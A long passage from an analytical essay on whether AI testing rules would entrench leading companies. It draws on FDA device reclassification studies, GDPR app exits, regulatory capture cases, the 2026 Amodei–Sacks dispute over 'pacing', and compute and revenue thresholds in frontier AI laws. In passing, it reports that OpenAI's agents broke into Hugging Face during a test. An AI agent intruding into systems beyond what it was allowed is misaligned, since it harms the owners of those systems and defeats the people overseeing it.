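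Early AI testing would probably resemble device review more than drug review, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a sufficient test for biological danger. The richest developers are likely to reach a threshold first, so the extra delay would fall on them. A smaller company that arrived a year later would benefit if the regulator had published what it learned. If the regulator kept its standards vague, every newcomer would have to work them out for itself, and companies that had already been through the process would keep an advantage.

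### What happened when the FDA relaxed device rules

The best evidence on entry comes from cases in which the FDA moved whole types of device to lighter review. American law sorts devices into three classes. Class III generally requires clinical evidence and formal approval, at an average cost of $75 million. Class II usually requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Class I generally requires only that the maker register its facility. (The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which had some reason to make regulation look expensive.)

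In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types the FDA had reclassified with similar types it had not. He used three comparison groups: types with similar histories of patents and applications, types that treat similar conditions, and types the FDA relaxed only later. The reclassified types and the comparison groups followed similar trends before the changes.

| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
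|---|---|---|
| Entry by new companies | Up 600 per cent | Up 72 per cent, judged by patents |
| Entry by companies that already made other devices | Fivefold increase | No clear change |
| Price of medical procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32 per cent |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, with some sign of more hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61 to 71 per cent |

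The 600 per cent increase starts from a very small base. Before the change, an average of one new company entered the market for each device type every ten years. Afterwards, about seven did. That is a large practical difference for a market that almost nobody entered, but it is still less than one new company a year.

Companies with the least FDA experience gained most. Rogers measured experience by the total time a company had already spent waiting for approvals. The least experienced quarter increased their device applications by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced quarter by about 50 per cent. The companies with the fewest assets also increased their patenting most. Size and FDA experience were unrelated in his data, so knowing how to get through the process seems to be a separate advantage from being able to pay for it. A grant can't make up for a startup's lack of experience,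 though the startup could hire someone who has done the work before.

Rogers also checked whether the new companies were established ones using other names. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after a change in 2008, only one was a subsidiary, and two were bought by other companies in the next 13 years.

These results support premise 4 better than Thomas's do, because they measure entry directly and involve rules that changed at different times for different products. But only 12 device types moved from Class III to Class II in the main analysis, all established products that the FDA judged safe enough for lighter review. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, argues that they differ greatly from other Class III devices, so the findings probably don't apply to that class as a whole. An earlier draft, Rogers (2023), found an effect in the same direction but of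 a different size, reporting a tenfold increase in new entry.

The strict rules seem to have held back established medical companies as well as startups. In Fiedler's summary of an earlier version, the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year for each type, and newcomers to the FDA process accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the increase. The summary doesn't divide the rest between companies already making the same type of device and companies moving in from another, but entry by makers of other devices also rose fivefold in Rogers's results. The equivalent in AI would be a rule that kept a large software company, as well as small challengers, out of the market for frontier models.

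Introducing a rule also differs from removing one. By the time the FDA relaxed its demands, companies and officials had years of experience with the products, and some companies had designs ready that they had shelved because approval cost too much. An AI rule would take effect while developers were still working out how to test for danger. Entry might fall more slowly than it rose in Rogers's data, or it might fall faster because of the early uncertainty.

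### Whether the lost competition was worth it

More entry doesn't necessarily make patients better off. Rogers found that procedure prices fell only for the low-risk devices that moved to Class I. When devices moved to Class II, many more companies entered and patients got more kinds of device, but prices hardly changed. But he could link only three of the 12 device types to outpatient procedures, so the price estimate is weak.

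Rogers attributes the apparent improvement in safety after the move to Class I mainly to lawsuits. Complying with Class II requirements had given companies some legal protection, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which have assets that injured patients can claim, whereas a small company can avoid paying by going bankrupt. Fiedler is doubtful about the improvement because the FDA's injury database was still expanding at the time. It began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the device types moved to Class I around then. A change in who reported injuries could distort the comparison between device types.

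Rogers's own results suggest relaxing rules only for mature products. He estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II, where review is lighter, stops making safety worse once that type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. These numbers come from fitting a straight line through a small set of devices and should not be applied literally to software. But the reason behind them still applies. Makers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails, and they have had very little time with large language models.

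Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, where testing requirements were less strict. Testing made entry slower and more expensive, but it also gave buyers valuable information about quality. In their estimated model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that would maximise the total benefit to companies and buyers, and the EU would have gained from more testing.

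So a rule can keep out competitors and still be worth having. But this result depends on the model of demand used, and on hospitals wanting to know whether the devices they buy will work. Most buyers of an AI model have less use for a test of whether it is dangerous, so an economist could not measure the test's benefit from buyers' choices in the same way.

Lighter review before sale also relies on later checks, which companies don't always complete. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

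### A privacy law that removed a third of apps

A law can reduce competition even if companies don't need approval before releasing a product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, sets rules for how companies collect and use personal data, but an app maker doesn't need a regulator's permission to release an ordinary app. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper in which Janssen and co-authors found that the law caused about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. They also estimated that it reduced consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them) by about a third.

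The number of apps that left is a poor measure of harm on its own. Some apps have almost no users, and losing an app that couldn't handle personal data lawfully may do little harm. The fall in consumer surplus is more worrying because it suggests that users lost apps they would have valued. But people who don't know how an app uses their data can't consider privacy when they choose it, so an estimate based on their choices would miss much of what the law was meant to protect.

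A change in Google's own app standards at about the same time could also look like an effect of the law. And one company can withdraw several apps and stay in business, so the result does not show that a third of developers disappeared or that the largest ones gained customers.

The GDPR suggests that AI rules could seriously damage competition even without requiring regulators' approval. Its duties applied to a very large number of small producers, many of whom earned little from each app. The closest equivalent in AI would be a modest duty on everyone who adapts and publishes a model. A much heavier duty on the few companies that train the strongest models might drive out fewer developers, because fewer would face it and they would have more to lose by leaving.

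### Where AI differs from drugs and devices

The strictest AI proposals share the main features of FDA review, including costly tests before release and a regulator that can refuse approval. An AI startup would also have to learn an unfamiliar process, which seems to have been a disadvantage in Rogers's data.

The average Class III approval, however, costs $75 million, about 40 times as much as the $1.9 million biology trial that Active Site ran. Adding one such trial to an AI company's costs should therefore not be expected to affect entry as much as removing a Class III review. The comparison would be more reasonable if a rule required repeated trials, outside auditors and expensive cyber tests for every release.

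Patents make testing easier to pay for in medicine. A drug company with a patent can keep out copies and charge a high price for years, which helps it recover the cost of trials. A small company can also raise money on the strength of the patent, or sell it to a larger one. An AI developer that passes a safety test gets no such protection, and a rival with a similar model may arrive within months. The same testing bill could therefore hurt a small AI developer more than a small drug company.

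Carpenter and Ezell point out that patents also cause drug companies to earn more from their newest products than from older ones. Even a very profitable company therefore depends on future approvals and has a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator. Leading AI companies also depend on new releases, but a group that publishes one open-weight model and then disbands does not, so the regulator would have little to threaten it with afterwards.

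Delay matters more when products become outdated quickly. If an AI model has 12 months before a better one replaces it, an eight-week wait takes up about 15 per cent of its commercial life. For a drug with 12 years of protected sales, the same wait takes up a little over 1 per cent. Medical devices last much longer than AI models, but losing protected time may still reduce research on them. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which the time a device spends in EU assessment shortens the useful life of its patent. In that model, three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13 per cent. This effect is calculated rather than observed, and the review says that until recently the evidence that delay under the EU's device rules reduces innovation was largely self-reports from people in the industry.

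Harm from medicines is also easier to measure than harm from AI. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, so a regulator knows which tests to request and roughly what the results mean. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes from advanced AI, and they warn that testers tend to examine only dangers they have already imagined. They give the example of American financial regulators, whose tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

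This uncertainty affects competition as well as safety. In Carpenter's model, noisier evidence lengthens the wait and increases the time a company saves by being familiar to the regulator. In the simplified example above, doubling *σ*² to 24 raises the unknown company's wait from nine months to 18 and the familiar company's from six to 12, so the familiar company's lead grows from three months to six. Noisy tests could therefore entrench the leading AI companies more than expensive tests would, even if the regulator treated every company honestly.

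Finally, an unapproved drug usually goes unused, but Carpenter and Ezell note that people outside the company could use an unapproved AI model by stealing its weights or building something similar. Insurers also generally pay only for recognised treatments, which discourages the sale of unapproved medicines. Nothing comparable stops a business from downloading an unapproved model, so the FDA studies are little help in estimating how many customers a law-abiding developer would lose to one that ignored the rule or worked abroad.

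### Whether few firms are a cause or a condition

Medicine has both strict approval rules and very large companies, but the rules may not have caused the concentration. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may be feasible only in an industry with few firms, because the regulator has to know who is developing products, watch their tests and catch those who break the rules. They say nobody has proved this, but if they are right, concentration could come first and make approval rules possible.

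They also observe that medical research would be expensive, and so would favor large companies, even without the FDA. The same may be true of frontier AI, where chips and skilled researchers cost far more than tests. If governments introduced approval rules after a few companies had come to dominate the industry, the rules would appear to have caused that dominance.

This argument weakens broad comparisons between industries, but not the better studies. Rogers compares similar device types before and after the FDA changed the rules for some of them. Entry rose sharply when the FDA relaxed its requirements, which should not have happened if concentration alone had kept newcomers out. Thomas's finding that American regulation hurt small drug companies much more than large ones is also hard to explain by concentration alone. The rules seem to have added to concentration even if they also depended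 on it.

Close supervision of banks requires many staff and a lot of data. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. Regulated companies often have to set up compliance departments, which produce the records that officials need to supervise them. A large AI company can do this fairly easily, but a group of ten researchers would have to spend a significant part of its time producing these records.

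How many AI developers a regulator could supervise depends partly on how they train their models. As long as the strongest models need enormous data centers, the companies that own those centers can help a regulator find out who is training such models. If small groups become able to build equally capable models on ordinary rented computers, that method will stop working. An approval rule would then restrict the small developers who came forward, while many others went unnoticed. Officials might respond by limiting who could rent computing power or publish weights, which would protect the largest companies much more than the original test did.

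## Regulatory capture: who shapes the rules and for whom

In Carpenter's model of drug approval, an honest regulator favors familiar companies even without lobbying. Many critics of AI testing rules make the more serious charge of regulatory capture, that the leading companies are shaping the rules for their own benefit. Adding up the cost of tests cannot establish that charge.

### Stigler's theory and a harder standard of proof

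George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry can acquire from politicians in return for votes and money. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Dickinson draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the public often loses in this exchange. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $3 each and earns three companies $100 million each. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over $3, but each company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still gain $80 million.

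This explains why industries try to capture regulators, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is the product of capture. An industry may gain from a rule it did nothing to arrange. Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

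Carpenter and Moss also say that capture comes in degrees. It can be so bad that the public would be better off with no regulation, but an industry can also skew a rule in its favor and leave it doing more good than harm. So even proof of capture wouldn't settle premise 5, which concerns whether a testing rule's benefits outweigh its harm to competition.

### The airline board

The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled interstate air routes and fares from 1938, is the textbook example of a regulator that protected incumbents. Critics say it admitted no new major airline in 40 years, which is accurate for the trunk airlines, the large carriers on the main routes. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that between 1950 and 1974 the board had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service and had granted none. However, the board had licensed some smaller local airlines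 in the 1940s.

The law required the newcomer to prove that "public convenience and necessity" called for the new service. Established airlines could argue at the hearing that it didn't.

There is good evidence that this hurt the public. Airlines that flew only within California, which the board didn't control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. The industry's intent is harder to establish. The airlines' trade association supported the 1938 law, and most large airlines later fought its repeal (United was an exception). But Congress passed the law during the Depression, partly to steady an industry full of failing companies. Legislators may have wanted to restrict entry from the start, in which case the airlines didn't need to divert the board from its purpose. Deregulation also fits Stigler's theory badly. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's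 chairman in 1977, began easing limits on entry before Congress acted, which an industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to stop.

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it shifted part of the burden of proof to opponents of a new service, who now had to show that it was inconsistent with public convenience and necessity. Congress kept safety certification, which was handled by a different agency, so a new airline still had to prove that it could fly safely.

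An AI testing law would be more like safety certification if developers only had to prove something about the danger of their models. It would start to look like the old board if incumbents could contest a newcomer's application or officials could ask whether the market needed another model.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

Occupational licensing, the source of Ng's hair-braiding example, affects far more people. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2010 that 29 per cent of American workers needed a government licence, and that having one was associated with about 15 per cent higher pay. Stigler's theory would predict higher pay, but better training could also explain it, so it is weak evidence of capture.

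A North Carolina case offers evidence of intent to protect incumbents from competition. Practising dentists held most of the seats on the state's dental board. When non-dentists began offering cheap teeth whitening, the board ordered them to stop. According to the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, dentists had complained to the board mainly about the newcomers' low prices, and few complaints mentioned harm to customers. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates isn't exempt from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

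This case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard better than the airline case does, because the record connects the complaints to the orders. It still isn't an argument against licensing dentists, since few people want dental surgery from someone untrained. The problem was that the dentists decided for themselves which services their monopoly covered. In AI, the corresponding decision is what counts as adequate elicitation. A testing law could be sound in principle and still exclude competitors if employees of the leading companies made that decision.

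### Heavy rules and weak rules

Capture can also weaken regulation. The Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. Companies falsified safety records, and officials approved inspection reports without checking them. This endangered workers and the sea, but it probably did little to keep rival drillers out, since small companies can also profit from lax inspections.

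The entrenchment argument depends on capture that makes rules more burdensome, at least for the largest companies' rivals. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best study of capture in AI policy, notes that most commentators on AI consider only this kind, although the academic literature now also covers capture that makes rules lighter.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. Dickinson likewise argues that dominant companies promote their internal methods as "best practices" because rivals with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to adopt them. He gives the example of California's privacy law, whose early drafts defined personal information so broadly that they threatened many smaller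 advertising companies, while the largest platforms could still argue that their practices fell outside the rule.

For AI testing, a rule requiring tests that leading companies already run seems a more realistic worry than a rule that is expensive for everyone. A leading company might well ask for the first kind of rule, but it has no reason to ask for a test it would struggle to pass.

### What policy experts feared

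Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none of those contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that placed duties on the businesses using a model instead of the company that made it.

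Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. The other thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars.

The first of these reasons no longer holds, since AI companies now have large revenues to protect. The second is a version of the argument that the need for chips and data already keeps rivals out, which is fairly convincing for companies training the most expensive models but not for the companies that follow them or people who adapt existing models. The sample was also small and not random, but it consisted of people whose work involved watching AI lobbyists, and most of them thought the lobbyists were pushing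 for less regulation.

Most of the experts also didn't believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, but they described many channels of influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research, often through funding, in 10. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. They add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

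The interviews also show how hard Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is to meet. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also named innovation and competitiveness. Someone who cares most about preventing harm could see a strict testing rule as a shift toward the public interest, while someone who cares most about innovation or competitiveness could see it as a shift away.

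### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reported 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles, a number that people could easily misuse. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw.

The researchers drew 25 articles from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the second, so the choice of articles clearly affected the results.

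On first reading, the two annotators marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they agreed on none. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. This made the final labels more careful, but another pair of annotators might have reached a different total.

An instance in this count also falls well short of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a company can lobby and fail, or lobby for something that benefits the public. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs.

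The lobbying category doesn't separate requests for stricter rules from requests for looser ones, which is the main problem with using these findings to assess the entrenchment argument. The findings that indicate a direction mostly concern weaker rules. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most frequent category was avoiding existing law, including antitrust, privacy and copyright law.

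### Why AI rules may be exposed

Some writers argue that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture, whatever has happened so far. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which Longterm Wiki summarises, Thomas Metcalf accepts that safety rules have wide support but warns that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. He points to the field's technical complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Dickinson, who cites Metcalf, adds that even officials who hire technical experts will not know how companies use their systems, so they have to ask the companies.

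Ball expects the same difficulty and thinks it can arise without corruption, because regulators and company staff meet constantly and may over time come to see the problems the same way. But he also observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of trying to create new barriers.

These are good reasons to expect capture, but capture could make the rules either stricter or looser. An official who depends on a company to explain its tests may accept a demanding standard that suits the company, or may accept its assurance that no standard is needed. The concentration of power makes both easier. Capture in favor of incumbents is most likely when the leading companies agree on what they want, and so far they have often disagreed.

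### The quarrel of September 2026

In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond, and he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

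They did so in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test and Amodei had published a second essay. In it, he urged companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article, quotes the essay's main proposals. Amodei thought regulating all American frontier companies would work best, because regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. He wanted permanent evaluators inside the companies and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said he agreed about pacing.

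David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced. He told the two men to go ahead and slow down, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and so needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel and to have evaluators police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He said he would take it as proof of "another bid for regulatory capture" if they didn't slow down on their own.

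Sacks's argument is partly persuasive. A company that believes its next model is too dangerous to build doesn't need a law to stop building it, and, as Sacks points out, a seriously damaging cyberattack could expose it to large claims. But whether a company stops voluntarily is a poor test of its sincerity. A company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone, because its customers would move to a rival that hadn't. Amodei preferred regulation to voluntary promises because it would bind unwilling companies.

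Sacks's alternative also raises the problem he complains about. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". Antitrust law examines agreements between competitors to hold back a product, so asking for a waiver isn't suspicious in itself. The waiver's scope matters a great deal, though. Companies would gain little commercially from being allowed to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but if they were allowed to discuss release dates, they could use safety as an excuse to delay costly improvements together.

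The American Conservative makes the economic case for calling this a cartel. Leading AI companies spend heavily on training because each fears being overtaken. If they all slow down at once, they can spend less without losing their positions. The article compares embedded evaluators to public railway rates, which once let railway companies catch members of a price-fixing agreement who secretly offered discounts. The comparison works only if the evaluators' findings reach the other companies, since a cartel would gain little from evaluators who reported to a government in confidence.

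Pacing would entrench the leading companies only if it also bound their followers, a difficulty neither critic addresses. In September the software organisation Mozilla put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If the leaders delayed their next models by three months and nobody else did, they would lose most of that lead. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies away from the frontier. The September proposal, as quoted, covers American frontier companies. But an agreement with China, which he also favors, could slow the open-weight developers that compete with Anthropic on price.

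### Whether METR is independent

Sacks also attacked the evaluator METR, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

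If the article is right about these connections, they are a good reason to require disclosure, but they are not evidence that METR has softened a finding about Anthropic or hardened one about a competitor. Showing that would require comparing METR's reports on different companies or finding a case where it treated similar behavior differently, and neither article does this.

The structural worry remains that an evaluator that was lenient with one company and strict with its rivals could entrench that company, even under a neutral law. Wei and colleagues report similar concerns about private evaluators in general, who may depend on the companies they assess and attend the same events as them. Hiring Accenture, as Anthropic has done, avoids METR's alleged personal ties but means that the company under review pays its evaluator directly.

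The charge of capture against Amodei is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Critics can show that he has asked for a policy, and perhaps that he has a commercial motive. But until a government adopts the policy, there is no shift to measure against the public interest.

### Companies on both sides

The largest companies have mostly not welcomed testing rules, although they should have if those rules clearly protected incumbents. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

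Most of the money has also gone to opponents of regulation. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. OpenAI's president has therefore funded opposition to regulation while its chief executive has spoken in favor of licensing and pacing. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned a trade association that spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

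Smaller companies lobby too. According to Wei and colleagues, Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the startup Mistral and then pressed for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. The exemption might have helped competition, since Mistral was challenging much larger American companies. But it would also have been a private benefit won through political connections, and many people would call it capture if Google had obtained it.

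Hviid and Olczak's theory suggests why large companies might resist a testing law. An incumbent profits from a fixed cost only if the cost drives a competitor out of the market. If all the large companies expect to survive, the law just costs each of them money. It costs less for a company that already runs most of the required tests. Anthropic fits this description, and its advantage might be greatest over equally large companies that have spent less on testing.

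Most incumbents' opposition to SB 1047 is therefore decent evidence that they did not expect to profit from it. It doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to startups, because a rule that costs Google money can still put a small competitor out of business.

### From motive to effect

Commentators often explain alliances over regulation with the story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans helped their illegal trade. R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who provide moral cover for companies that want protection. The story fits opponents of regulation equally well, with idealistic defenders of open science as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers. Neither version shows whether the regulation is justified.

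The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends equal scepticism toward companies that lobby for rules and companies that lobby against them. It also warns that officials can abuse accusations of capture. For example, an official can please companies that oppose regulation by denouncing the companies that support it.

People who follow the industry often see mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' fears are genuine, but he warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies at the time. The timing is weaker evidence in Amodei's case, because he asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when those models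 were a much smaller threat.

How much a company's support for a safety rule should change anyone's mind depends on how the company chooses which rules to support. Suppose half of all proposed safety rules are good. A sincere and fairly well-informed company supports 80 per cent of the good rules and 40 per cent of the bad ones, so its support raises the chance that a rule is good from 50 to 67 per cent. A cynical company supports whatever is profitable. If profitable rules are as likely to be good as any others, its support leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

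Anyone who suspects a company's motives for endorsing a rule has reason to ignore the endorsement. They have reason to oppose the rule itself only if rules that profit incumbents tend to be worse than other rules. That may be true, since keeping out rivals is itself a harm. But Grennan and Town estimated that American medical device testing was about as strict as it should have been, even though it slowed entry, so critics have to make the case against each rule separately.

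Sincerity is also a poor guide to a rule's effects. An executive who truly fears biological weapons may propose requiring a test that her staff already run, without noticing that only three or four companies could run it.

### Making a rule harder to capture

Most proposals to resist capture try to make officials less dependent on the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding for researchers and auditors. A regulator that can run its own tests for danger doesn't have to rely on a company to define a good test. The main difficulty is recruiting, because people with the right skills can usually earn more at the companies they would supervise, and a strict ban on moving between government and industry would further reduce the number of candidates.

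Disclosure is easier to arrange but probably weaker. One expert thought publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly, and most doubted transparency alone would be enough. Several thought it would be nearly impossible to fix the cultural side of capture, such as politicians' admiration for successful founders, with specific measures.

When a group joins the rulemaking process may matter more than whether the process is formally open to it. A European expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a bill is drafted could be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Public comment periods come later, and large companies have the staff to answer every question in them, while many open-source developers do not. A government could pay a public advocate to take part from the beginning. To guard against entrenchment, that advocate would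 need to represent both the general public and future startups, which can't yet lobby for themselves.

The airline and dental boards suggest some narrower protections. Incumbents should have no right to contest a competitor's application, and people who work for them should not hold a majority on the body that sets the tests. Officials should consider only danger, not whether the market has room for another model. They should publish what evidence they will accept, so that a newcomer doesn't need to hire a former official to find out.

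All of these protections have drawbacks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that wider participation slows policymaking, which is a serious problem when models change every few months. Keeping company staff out of test design would also exclude many of the people who know most about elicitation. A regulator could ask for their advice, publish it, and have outsiders decide how strict the test should be.

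## Exempting small developers by compute, revenue or spending

Exempting small developers is a simple answer to premise 3, since a startup outside the law pays nothing for proof, however expensive it is. Deciding which developers to exempt is harder, because officials would like to exempt those that are both short of money and harmless, and many are only one or the other.

### What each threshold stands in for

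A compute threshold applies a rule only to models trained with more than a stated number of operations (FLOP). It serves as a rough measure of both a model's ability and its developer's wealth. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* observes that training computation predicts a model's performance reasonably well, and that any company able to pay for 10²⁶ operations must be well funded. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that no research identifies models above 10²⁶ operations as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

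A training-cost threshold is set in dollars rather than operations, so it measures more directly whether a developer can afford a test. A company that spends $100 million on training can probably afford another $7.2 million for testing. But training cost becomes a poorer guide to a model's ability as better methods let developers train more capable models for the same money.

An entity threshold depends on a company's revenue or its spending on AI. Revenue roughly indicates what the company can pay, and spending indicates how close to the frontier it is working. The two measures can differ. Z.ai, for example, has modest revenue but makes some of the most capable open-weight models. A laboratory with no revenue could still easily pay for both a frontier model and the tests if it had raised $3 billion.

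### What the laws demand

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights.

In its final form, SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that the bill would have covered versions of these models on which another company had spent $10 million or more. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled.

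California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) that share two thresholds. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" with light duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York's act originally also had a $100 million training-cost threshold, until legislators aligned its coverage with California's.

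The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places light duties on smaller frontier developers. When one releases a model, it must publish a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and from 2028 it must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York don't require the audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

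The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives, would create three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both totaled over 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The revenue threshold for this top tier averages about $1.7 billion a year.

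| Law or bill | Scope | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, reasonable care, yearly audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
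| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports, yearly audit | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Disclosure, then an audit, then a licensed verifier | In House committees |

The FRONTIER Act could still change a great deal. It was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't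 pass it before the current session ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again.

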